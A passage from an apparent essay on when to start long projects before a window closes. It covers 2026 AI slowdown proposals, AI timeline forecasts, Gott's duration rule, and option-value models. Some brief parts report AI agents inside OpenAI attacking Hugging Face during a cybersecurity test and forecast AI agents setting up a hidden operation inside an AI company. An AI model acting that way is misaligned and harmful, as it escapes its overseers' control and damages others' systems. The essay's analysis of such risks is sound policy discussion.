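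Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Governments were less welcoming. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

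Two limited agreements followed that month. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police".

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. He also announced two measures at Anthropic:

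- The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better against theft and to improve its alignment.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted Anthropic's training delay. UA.News adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' abilities to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continued during the delay. Hours after the CEO's essay appeared, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI also suggested tracking progress by how well its models predict text,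 which would give companies and regulators a common measure of speed.

Outsiders cannot confirm how long Anthropic's delay was because, as the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Its author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

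The length of the waiting period has also drawn criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach dangerous abilities, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

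According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. Over six generations that would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he hopes for. This is an upper limit, since companies could continue their research with older models while they waited.

Whether a year or two would be enough is disputed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He concludes that a purely American slowdown would fail because the United States does not have that large a lead. Amodei himself estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland would pause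 research at once to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. Domestic law might provide much of the time needed if Amodei is right about how much that is, but if Lifland is right, almost everything depends on an agreement with China.

### The case for a longer window

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea of a race against an approaching superintelligence. They distinguish the invention of a method from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Where mistakes can kill people, regulation and caution slow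 adoption further.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits their account. Mint's columnist observes that AI is solving research problems in mathematics while his bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Ord makes a related point about superintelligence, comparing a system that became extremely intelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks the experience to run a large company. He thinks acquiring that experience might take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

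Slow adoption gives less protection against the kind of accident that happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, led by a prototype model that no customer had ever used. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on ordinary security measures, such as access limits, audits, monitoring and systems that fail safely. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. To the extent that OpenAI had neglected such measures, the breach supports their view, but it also counts against it, because a leading company had failed to take them while working on a cybersecurity test.

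They also see both an advantage and a danger in keeping AI in few hands, and would prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and disease. If a handful of companies run the systems everyone relies on, one failure can affect everyone, and those companies gain a great deal of power.

The fastest forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research, which has not fully happened. *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, who wrote in his second essay that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future". People still choose the research questions and correct the mistakes, so progress would slow if they stopped. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in ability. He thinks the outcome largely depends on whether further progress needs many small adjustments,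 which current models may be able to make, or rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce.

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive range from months to decades. The longest come from surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, including the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*, think it could happen much sooner. The web page *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei also gave a short estimate.

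| Source | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2026 | AI agents can set up a hidden operation inside an AI company | Probably within six months |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI can do all remote work, or overthrow governments | Possibly within a year, if trends continue |
| Amodei, early 2026 | AI builds its own next generation without human help | Possibly in one to two years |
| Ord, July 2026 | AI at least doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it wanted to | Even chance by 2038 |
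| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| Survey of experts in 2016, as reported by McAleese | AI can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2066 |

The forecasts in the table vary partly because they cover different events. An AI could build its successor years before any system was able to take over the world, so Amodei and Ord might both be right. Another reason is that the first three rows describe what might happen soon, while the last three give dates by which the forecasters think the event has an even chance of happening. Mowshowitz adds that the event he describes might also not happen within a year.

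The surveys are weak evidence for a late date. When AI Impacts asked researchers the same question a year before the 2023 survey, their answer was 2060. An estimate that moves 13 years in one year could easily move again, and both surveys came before the agents of 2026. The researchers were also inconsistent. They gave 2116 as the date when machines could fully take over every occupation, though that should follow soon after machines can do every task. Forecasts of an early date also deserve suspicion, because some come from people who sell AI or whose work attracts attention when danger seems close.

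Ord can't rule out that AI of the kind he describes will arrive within nine months, but he thinks this is unlikely. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival while building treaties and institutions that will take many years to establish. He thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to plan around the same date.

### Why other projects might wait for AI

Controllable AI might also make other long-term projects much easier. McAleese expects a well-aligned superintelligence to devise defences against asteroids and to help people settle space. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone who believes even part of this has a reason to postpone projects that would otherwise take generations.

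The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a project needs *T* years of work at today's speed, and that AI will multiply the speed by *s* after *D* years, before the project could finish. Builders who start now need

*D* + (*T* − *D*)/*s* years,

while builders who wait for AI need *D* + *T*/*s*. Waiting delays completion by only *D*/*s* years.

If a Mars town needs 60 years of work and AI doubles the speed of that work 12 years from now, builders who start today finish in 36 years, and builders who wait for the AI finish in 42. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, they finish in 16.8 and 18 years. Waiting then delays the town by only 1.2 years, and it saves 12 years of spending on rockets that might soon be obsolete.

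Several things could undermine this calculation. AI can't change how often Earth and Mars come into position for a flight, and it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years. The speed-up might also come late or never, in which case builders who had waited for it would have lost the full 12 years. Delay also harms people alive now. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

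Both the hopes and the fears about AI weaken the case for rushing a project such as a Mars town. If AI turns out well, people can build the town later with much less effort. If a misaligned system takes control, a town founded earlier might not survive either. An early start is most useful if AI progresses slowly and something else, such as a war, threatens to close the window.

The same reasoning does not justify postponing control of AI. Companies hope that AI will speed up safety research, but Lifland calls their plans nebulous and doubts that the problem is only a year or two from a solution. Researchers who rely on an AI system for advice on making AI safe also need an independent way to check that advice.

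## Estimating how long a window will stay open

People who forecast AI progress can follow trends in what the systems do. For many other windows, nobody has a trend, a model of the causes or a record of similar cases. The astrophysicist Richard Gott, whose warning about spaceflight influenced Gilster, devised a forecasting method that requires knowing only how long something has lasted so far.

### Gott's rule

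In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand (Gott 1997, *A grim reckoning*). He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he was on an ordinary holiday and had arrived at no particular moment in the Wall's history, so there was an even chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over, and its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, three-quarters would be over, and its future would be a third as long as its past. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

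Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993, using a 95% range. Let *t*ₚ be the time something has lasted and *t*_f the time it has left. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has passed,

*r* = *t*ₚ / (*t*ₚ + *t*_f),

is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. There is a 95% chance that *r* lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. When *r* is 1/40, the future is 39 times as long as the past. When *r* is 39/40, the future is 1/39 as long. So, with 95% probability,

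*t*ₚ/39 < *t*_f < 39*t*ₚ.

The same reasoning works for any multiple *Y*. The future is longer than *Y* times the past whenever *r* is below 1/(1 + *Y*), and the chance of that is 1/(1 + *Y*).

Gott calls his assumption the Copernican principle. Astronomers since Copernicus have successfully assumed that Earth occupies no special place, and Gott extends the idea to moments in time. He excludes cases where the observer is present because of the thing's age. For example, a wedding guest can't use the rule one minute after the vows to conclude that the marriage has a 97.5% chance of ending within 39 minutes, because the guest came to see it begin.

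### The same result from the Jeffreys prior

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution representing their beliefs before they see the evidence, and then adjust it to account for that evidence. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, derives his rule this way from a prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for quantities of unknown size. The Jeffreys prior assigns equal probability to each order of magnitude, so a total between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000.

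Jeffreys imagined a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? Jeffreys's answer was that there is an even chance of at least 200 and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. For durations, the calculation has four steps:

1. Before we know its age, the probability density of the total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*.
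2. If we arrive at a random moment of a life of length *T*, the probability density of finding the age *t*ₚ is 1/*T*. It is zero if *T* is shorter than *t*ₚ.
3. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/*T*² for all durations longer than *t*ₚ. Scaled so that the probabilities add up to one, it is *t*ₚ/*T*².
4. Adding up this density over all durations above (1 + *Y*)*t*ₚ gives

P(*T* > (1 + *Y*)*t*ₚ) = 1/(1 + *Y*).

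### Forecasts for spaceflight and for humanity

Gott applied the rule to human spaceflight, which began in 1961, and to *Homo sapiens*. The table's figures for 2026 and all its chances of ending within ten years come from putting the programme's present age into his formula, not from Gott's own calculations.

| | Age in years | 95% range for the future | Even chance of lasting at least | Chance of ending within ten years |
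|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight, in 1993 | 32 | 10 months to 1,248 years | 32 more years | 24% |
| Human spaceflight, in 2006 | 45 | 1.2 to 1,755 years | 45 more years | 18% |
| Human spaceflight, in 2026 | 65 | 1.7 to 2,535 years | 65 more years | 13% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 200,000 more years | 0.005% |

Gott concludes that the space programme is "in much greater danger" of ending soon than the species is. If the programme ended, people might be confined to Earth for the rest of their history, exposed to whatever eventually kills species that live on one planet. In 2006 he urged founding a self-supporting Mars colony within 45 years, and he gave spaceflight an even chance of lasting that long.

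Part of this conclusion follows without the rule, because a human space programme can't outlast humanity. The rule adds the size of the difference, giving a 61% chance that the programme will end within the next century and a 0.05% chance that humanity will.

Gott's figure for the species is hard to accept because almost all of our 200,000 years passed without nuclear weapons or laboratories that could alter a virus. Gott points out that it resembles a forecast based on other mammals, whose species last two million years on average. That forecast would give us between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. Gott's rule gives a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated 1%.

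### Why each year of survival lengthens the forecast

Under the rule, spaceflight in 1993 had an even chance of lasting until 2025. By 2006 that date had moved to 2051, and it has now moved to 2091. Each year that spaceflight continues makes the date two years later.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, examines this pattern, in which things that have lasted longer can expect to last longer still. Such a thing might really become sturdier with age, but he shows that the pattern also appears when its hazard rate never changes, provided that we don't know what the rate is. If every constant rate from zero up to a maximum *K* is equally likely beforehand, the overall chance of surviving for a time *t* is

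(1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*).

Once *Kt* is large, this is very close to 1/(*Kt*), so doubling the time halves the chance of survival, just as in Gott's rule.

Suppose that in 1961 the hazard rate for human spaceflight was equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, for an average of 3%. A programme with the higher rate would probably have ended by 1993, so its survival until then made the lower rate more likely and brought the average down to 1.8%. By 2026 it was 1.3%. The average fell because people learned that the programme had probably been fairly safe all along, not because the programme became safer.

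Ord finds that the forecast of how much longer something will last can lengthen as it ages, even if it is growing more fragile, so long as its hazard rate doesn't rise too fast. Human mortality rises too fast, roughly exponentially in later life, so an 80-year-old can't expect to live another 80 years. The effect also fades eventually if the hazard rate is known to be above some minimum.

Waiting lowers a project's chance of finishing before a window closes, even though the forecast lengthens for as long as the window stays open. By Gott's rule, a thirty-year project that depends on human spaceflight has a 68% chance of finishing before spaceflight ends if it begins now. If its builders wait ten years and spaceflight continues, the chance will have risen to 71%. But there is a 13% chance that spaceflight will end during those ten years, so a project planned to start after the wait has a 62%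 chance of finishing.

### The tests

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed as running in New York and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. *Marisol* had run for 7 days and lasted another 10, while *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. Ord reports that 42 of the shows had closed by 2016, all within their predicted 95% ranges.

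Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in office on that day. In his 2007 paper, 312 cases were decided, assuming that nobody would still hold office after the age of 100, and 295 of them (94.55%) fell within the range.

These results are less impressive than they look, because on any ordinary day about 95% of the things in progress will be in the middle 95% of their lives, whatever determines how long they last. Gott calculated that the rule would succeed for 96% of all the people alive in 1993. Yet *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) points out that it gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150. The rule can be right about the whole group and still be badly wrong about most of its members, because it underestimates how much time the young have left and overestimates it for the old.

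The ranges are also very wide, with an upper limit 1,521 times the lower one. In 1996 Gott predicted that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and he counts this as a success. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that the rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then. Assuming that all the teams were equally good would have given them a 26% chance.

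Caves, a physicist, proposed a harder test. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 against each of the six dogs over ten years old doing so, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied to a random dog from the whole list, not to the oldest dogs, which were special by definition. All six had died by the middle of 2008, before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

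Gott's answer is correct about the dogs, but it creates a difficulty for his forecast of spaceflight. He knew the programme was 32 years old and used that number to predict its future, just as Caves used the ages of the dogs. Nobody had picked the programme at random from a list without looking at its age.

A study of 2,256 political leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, which Gott quotes, gives better support to the idea behind his rule. It found that time already spent in power was the best predictor of how long a leader would stay. Leaders who have lasted longer therefore tend to have longer left, as Gott's rule requires, even if his exact formula is wrong, whereas old dogs tend to have less time left than young ones.

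### The dispute over priors

In a 1994 letter to *Nature*, P. Buch objected that any forecast of an unknown duration must start from a prior, and that Gott's rule follows from a prior whose probabilities add up to infinity. Buch also noted that the rule fails for a radioactive atom with a known decay rate, because the atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has existed. Gott replied that he meant the rule for cases where the rate is unknown. Caves agrees with Gott that the infinite prior is harmless, because the probabilities it leads to add up to one.

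Caves objects, differently, that the calculation with the Jeffreys prior ignores the fact that someone who comes across a thing in progress is more likely to have found a long-lasting one. Suppose that civilisations start equally many space programmes of two kinds, one lasting 10 years and the other 1,000. At a random moment, an observer is 100 times as likely to find a long programme running as a short one. But a long programme found running is only a hundredth as likely to be in its fifth year. The two effects cancel, so an observer who finds a programme in its fifth year should still think both kinds equally likely. On this view, learning the age of anything only rules out the durations it has already exceeded.

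Gott's calculation would instead make the short programme 100 times as likely as the long one. Gott starts by assuming that the programme we are observing is equally likely to be short or long, whereas Caves starts by assuming that short and long programmes are equally common among all those that ever exist.

Gott replies that the cancellation holds only if we know how long such things typically last. If we don't know whether the typical length is a decade or a millennium, he applies the Jeffreys prior to the typical length itself and gets his formula again. Caves, arguing the other side, shows that Gott's rule follows if the prior for all programmes is proportional to 1/*T*² instead of 1/*T*. He accepts the rule as the best available in a similar case, when "you can't identify any time scales".

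The philosophers Monton and Kierland give the fullest defence in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two of them erupting, one for the past 10 minutes and the other for the past 10 years. The visitor would be much more surprised to see the older one stop than the younger one. They answer Caves by letting the prior describe only the geysers erupting now, so that it already includes the extra weight for long-lasting ones. They admit that rationality doesn't require this choice. Their main argument for it is a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that only the Jeffreys prior gives the same predictions whatever the starting date and unit of time.

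The philosopher Elliott Sober rejects the whole approach and thinks people without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that a forecaster can use Gott's rule until the data arrive. They also show that the rule gives consistent answers over time. A visitor who applies it at 10 minutes, waits another 10 and adjusts for the geyser's survival gets the same answer as one who first applies it at 20 minutes.

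But they concede that people often, perhaps always, know more than a thing's age and should then start from a different prior. For most real cases, they defend a weaker claim, that older things will often last longer. That claim makes spaceflight's 65 years mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish the 13% or the 2,535 years.

### What to count as the programme

Even someone who accepts the rule has to decide what has lasted for 65 years. The table applies the rule to several things that began at different times and might all matter to a Mars project.

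| What is being counted | Began | Age in 2026 | Even chance of lasting until | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight by anyone | 1961 | 65 | 2091 | 13% |
| Continuous human presence in orbit | 2000 | 26 | 2052 | 28% |
| China's human spaceflight | 2003 | 23 | 2049 | 30% |
| Private companies carrying people to orbit | 2020 | 6 | 2032 | 63% |

These forecasts don't fit together well. American human spaceflight also began in 1961, so the rule gives it a 13% chance of ending within ten years. Human spaceflight as a whole could end only if both the American and Chinese programmes ended, and if the two were independent, the chance of that would be about 4%. Yet the rule gives human spaceflight as a whole a 13% chance of ending. A war or a depression could stop both programmes together, which would explain some of the difference, but the rule takes neither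 into account.

Breaks in activity cause another problem. Gott's upper limit of 1,248 years is the total of all future years of human spaceflight, however many interruptions there are. An end within ten years would therefore mean that nobody ever flies in space again, even if humanity lasts for another 200,000 years. A 13% chance of that seems far too high. It is more believable as the chance of a long interruption, but spaceflight could recover from one, as American flights to the Moon are now doing. The window for Mars could also close while crews continued to visit Earth orbit.

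The same choice affects forecasts for humanity. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of the genus *Homo*, which is more than ten times as old. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that one person can apply the analysis to both. It also describes a version that counts people instead of years, and estimates that about 50 billion humans have been born so far. By Gott's rule, there is a 97.5% chance of at least 1.3 billion more births. At the current rate of about 130 million a year, those births would take only ten years, whereas counting years gives a minimum of 5,100 more years with the same probability.

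Gott also applies his argument to planets. We were born on the first planet that humans have lived on, which is like boarding tram number 1, so he infers an even chance that people will settle at least one more. In his 1997 article, he counted people instead and put the chance that we would settle the whole Galaxy at only about one in a billion, because settling it would place us in the first billionth of humanity.

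### What we know besides the programme's age

Gott agrees that relevant records can improve on his rule, and gives Bill Clinton's presidency as an example. On 27 May 1993 Clinton had been in office for 127 days, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the dates of elections, the two-term limit and the usual risks of death and removal narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days. Gott relies on age alone for spaceflight because we have no records of other species' space programmes.

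We do have records of human institutions, however. Caves argues that these have recognisable time scales, such as the generation or so over which their leaders and supporters change. He suggests a hazard rate at age *T* of

(1/*T*) × (*T*/*τ*)^*β*,

where *τ* is the time scale. If *β* is 0, this gives Gott's rule. If *β* is 1, the hazard rate is constant at 1/*τ*, and values between 0 and 1 let it fall with age more slowly than Gott's rule does. Caves tried a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, on the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave *Nature* a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years, a constant hazard rate gave it 13%, and a *β* of one half gave it about 30%.

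The next table applies the same three versions to human spaceflight at the age of 65. The 60-year time scale is only an illustration.

| Spaceflight continues for at least | Gott's rule | *β* of one half | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more years | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| 30 more years | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| 100 more years | 39% | 29% | 19% |
| 1,000 more years | 6% | 0.2% | less than one in ten million |

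The versions give nearly the same forecasts for the next few decades, which matter most to someone deciding whether to begin now. This is partly because the assumed time scale happens to be close to the programme's age. With a time scale of 20 years and a constant hazard rate, the chance of lasting ten more years would be only 61%. Forecasts for a thousand years depend almost entirely on the version used.

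Current information is more useful than any of these formulas for predicting the near future. NASA's Artemis schedule and the rivalry with China over the Moon make the window less likely to close in the next few years than its age alone would suggest.

For human spaceflight, at 65 years old, Gott's rule implies a hazard rate of about 1.5% a year. The superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity works out to about 0.12% a year. If both figures are roughly right, such catastrophes account for less than a tenth of the danger to human spaceflight, and most of the rest comes from smaller disasters, budgets and politics. Gott mainly feared that governments would cut off funding, as they had for the Ming voyages, and he wanted a colony that could survive without it.

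## Weighing action now against waiting

A project that begins in twenty years, after careful preparation, may be more likely to succeed than one that begins today. Whether a hazard rate like Gott's 1.5% a year justifies hurrying therefore depends on what people would gain by waiting.

### A break-even model

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, and it uses these quantities:

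- *p*₀ is the chance that the project succeeds if it begins now and no closing event stops it during the next *n* years.
- *p*₁ is the chance that it succeeds if people first spend those *n* years preparing and the window is still open at the end.
- *S* is the chance that no closing event happens during the *n* years. At a constant hazard rate *h*, it is (1 − *h*)^*n*.
- *e* is the share of closing events that a project already under way would survive.

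A project that begins now gets through the *n* years if nothing happens, or if something happens and the project survives it. Its chance of success is

*p*₀[*S* + *e*(1 − *S*)].

If people wait, a closing event leaves them with nothing to begin, so their chance of success is

*p*₁*S*.

Suppose the project has a 30% chance of success if it begins now and a 50% chance if it begins after twenty years of preparation. The table shows the overall chance of success at three hazard rates.

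| Hazard rate per year | Wait 20 years | Begin now, *e* = 1 | Begin now, *e* = 0.5 | Begin now, *e* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| 3% | 27% | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| 5% | 18% | 30% | 20% | 11% |

The two options are equally good when

*S* = *p*₀*e* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *p*₀*e*).

If the project would survive every closing event, acting now and waiting are equally good when *S* is 60%, a hazard rate of about 2.5% a year. If it would survive only half of them, they are equally good when *S* is 43%, a rate of about 4.1%. Below those rates, waiting is better. A more fragile project therefore needs a higher hazard rate to justify starting early.

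The risk of a global catastrophe alone is far below these thresholds. At the superforecasters' rate of about 0.12% a year, there is a 98% chance of getting through twenty years without one, so waiting would be worthwhile if preparation raised the chance of success from 30% to just 31%.

The result depends heavily on how much preparation helps. If twenty years of work raised the chance of success to only 35%, the threshold for a fully robust project would fall from 2.5% to 0.8%. If people postpone the project without doing that work, its chance of success may not rise at all, and could fall as engineers retire. In that case, any risk of a closing event that the project could have survived is a reason to begin now.

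### Why a shared hazard gives no reason to hurry

When *e* is zero, the choice is between *p*₀*S* and *p*₁*S*. Both are multiplied by *S*, the chance of escaping the closing event, so *S* doesn't affect which is better. Waiting is better whenever preparation helps, whether the danger is 1% a year or 20%.

A shared hazard may be an excellent reason to work on reducing that hazard, but it is not a reason to hurry with a project that the hazard would destroy anyway. Misaligned AI, for example, might destroy a Mars town.

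Most projects face a mixture of threats. Suppose a project has a 5% annual risk from a shared hazard and, independently, a 1% annual risk that governments will stop approving new projects of its kind while letting existing ones continue. The total risk is close to 6%, well above the 2.5% threshold, but only the 1% risk affects when to begin, and it is too low to justify starting early.

Advocates of haste can easily overestimate *e*, because starting a project does not make it robust. The Ming voyages and the nuclear work that the MacArthur Foundation funded were well under way but still depended on their sponsors when they lost support. For a project that needs sixty years to become self-sufficient, *e* may remain close to zero for most of that time. An early start still helps if the closing event comes late enough, because the project has had longer to become independent. However, the model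 would then have to cover much more than twenty years.

### Windows that may reopen, and the case of spaceflight

If a closed window has a chance *r* of reopening in time, waiting gives a chance of success of

*p*₁[*S* + *r*(1 − *S*)].

If *r* is one half and the project would survive everything, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 7.7% a year. If *r* is above *p*₀/*p*₁, which is 60% here, waiting is better however great the danger. This assumes that the preparations survive the closure, which is more plausible after a funding cut than after a war.

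By Gott's rule, human spaceflight has a 65/85, or 76%, chance of lasting another twenty years. A project that depends on it would therefore have a 38% chance of success if its builders waited, compared with at most 30% if they began now. On these numbers, the risk that spaceflight will end does not justify starting now, even if nothing could stop the project once it had begun and the window could never reopen.

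That conclusion would change if twenty years of preparation left the chance of success below 39%. It also depends on what closes the window. A project that relied entirely on China's human spaceflight programme, which is only 23 years old, would have a 27% chance of success if it waited, so starting now could be slightly better.

### Option value

The only benefit of waiting discussed so far is that people can prepare. They may also learn something that changes their minds about whether to go ahead. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for irreversible decisions, such as destroying a natural environment, and Claude Henry did so in the same year.

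Suppose that clearing a forest would bring in 30 from farming in the first period and 100 afterwards. Leaving it standing would bring in nothing in the first period, and afterwards the forest would be equally likely to be worth 200, perhaps because it contains a valuable medicine, or 20. An official who had to make a final decision at the start would clear the forest, because clearing it is worth 130 and keeping it is worth 110 on average.

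An official who can wait for one period will know what the forest is worth before deciding. The official will keep it if it is worth 200, or clear it and receive 100 if it is worth only 20. Waiting yields 150 on average, so it is better to leave the forest standing for now.

Learning raises the value of leaving the forest from 110 to 150. Arrow and Fisher called this difference of 40 the quasi-option value. If *K* and *C* are the later values of keeping and clearing, and E[ ] means the average over everything that might happen, it is

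E[max(*K*, *C*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*C*]).

The first term is the average result of choosing the better option after learning, and the second is the result of choosing the option that looks better beforehand. The difference cannot be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. But Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has this value only if people learn something by waiting. If nobody would ever find out whether the forest held a medicine, the official should clear it at once.

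Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that invests gives up the option to wait, so the value of that option is part of the cost of investing. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

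*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the two measures of option value differ, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. Quasi-option value is what learning adds once someone has decided to wait, which is 40 in the forest example. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much the official gains from being able to wait and learn at all, which is 20 (150 minus 130). An analyst who confuses the two could count the benefit of going ahead twice, or not at all.

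It is hard to say how large option value usually is. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to commit immediately instead of learning more for a year, they would need compensation worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than how researchers valued the forest in the first place.

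### When both choices are irreversible

A long-term project usually commits money and skilled people irreversibly, which favours waiting. But if the window may close for good, waiting can be irreversible too. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that delays cutting emissions may avoid spending money on unnecessary measures, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

We can compare the losses by multiplying each by its probability. Suppose a competitor might take the whole widget market during the year that Pindyck's company waits. Waiting is then worth $386 multiplied by the chance that the competitor doesn't take the market. If the chance that it does is more than 22%, the company should build now. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) finds that the risk of losing out to a rival reduces option value and may eliminate it.

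The break-even model allows the same comparison. Waiting is better if

*S*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *e*(1 − *S*)*p*₀.

The left side is the benefit of preparation multiplied by the chance that the window stays open. The right side is the loss of a project that would have survived the closing event if it had already begun. For spaceflight, with *e* at 1, the left side is about 15 percentage points and the right side is about 7.

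The model makes waiting look worse than it is because it leaves out the money people would save if they learned that the project is a bad idea. It also leaves out what they would gain from having the finished project twenty years sooner, and this second omission makes waiting look better than it is.

People can often take steps short of full commitment, such as training engineers, securing a site or building a prototype, that keep the window open while they learn. They can learn some things only by starting. Engineers have to run a life-support machine to find out how it wears out, so postponing the prototype would have little option value even if postponing the whole project had a great deal.

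### The wait calculation

Starting a project later can even mean finishing it sooner. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, considers when people should leave for Barnard's Star, about six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, travellers who leave early may arrive to find that passengers from a later ship have already settled there. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap, because people may keep putting off their departure as long as they expect a later ship to overtake them.

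Suppose that the journey would take *J* years at today's speed, and that speeds grow at a rate *g* a year. Travellers who leave after *t* years will arrive

*t* + *J*e^(−*gt*)

years from now. At first, each year of waiting takes more than a year off the journey, so the total falls. It is lowest when the journey has shortened to 1/*g* years, which happens after

ln(*gJ*)/*g*

years. Anyone who waits longer loses more time on Earth than they save on the way.

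Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years, on a journey that will take 145. The formula gives nearly the same answer if a ship leaving today would take 12,000 years and speeds grow by 0.7% a year, though both inputs are reconstructed from his result. If the energy available for a ship grew as fast as the economy, speeds would grow half as fast, because energy rises with the square of speed.

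| Departure | Length of journey | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
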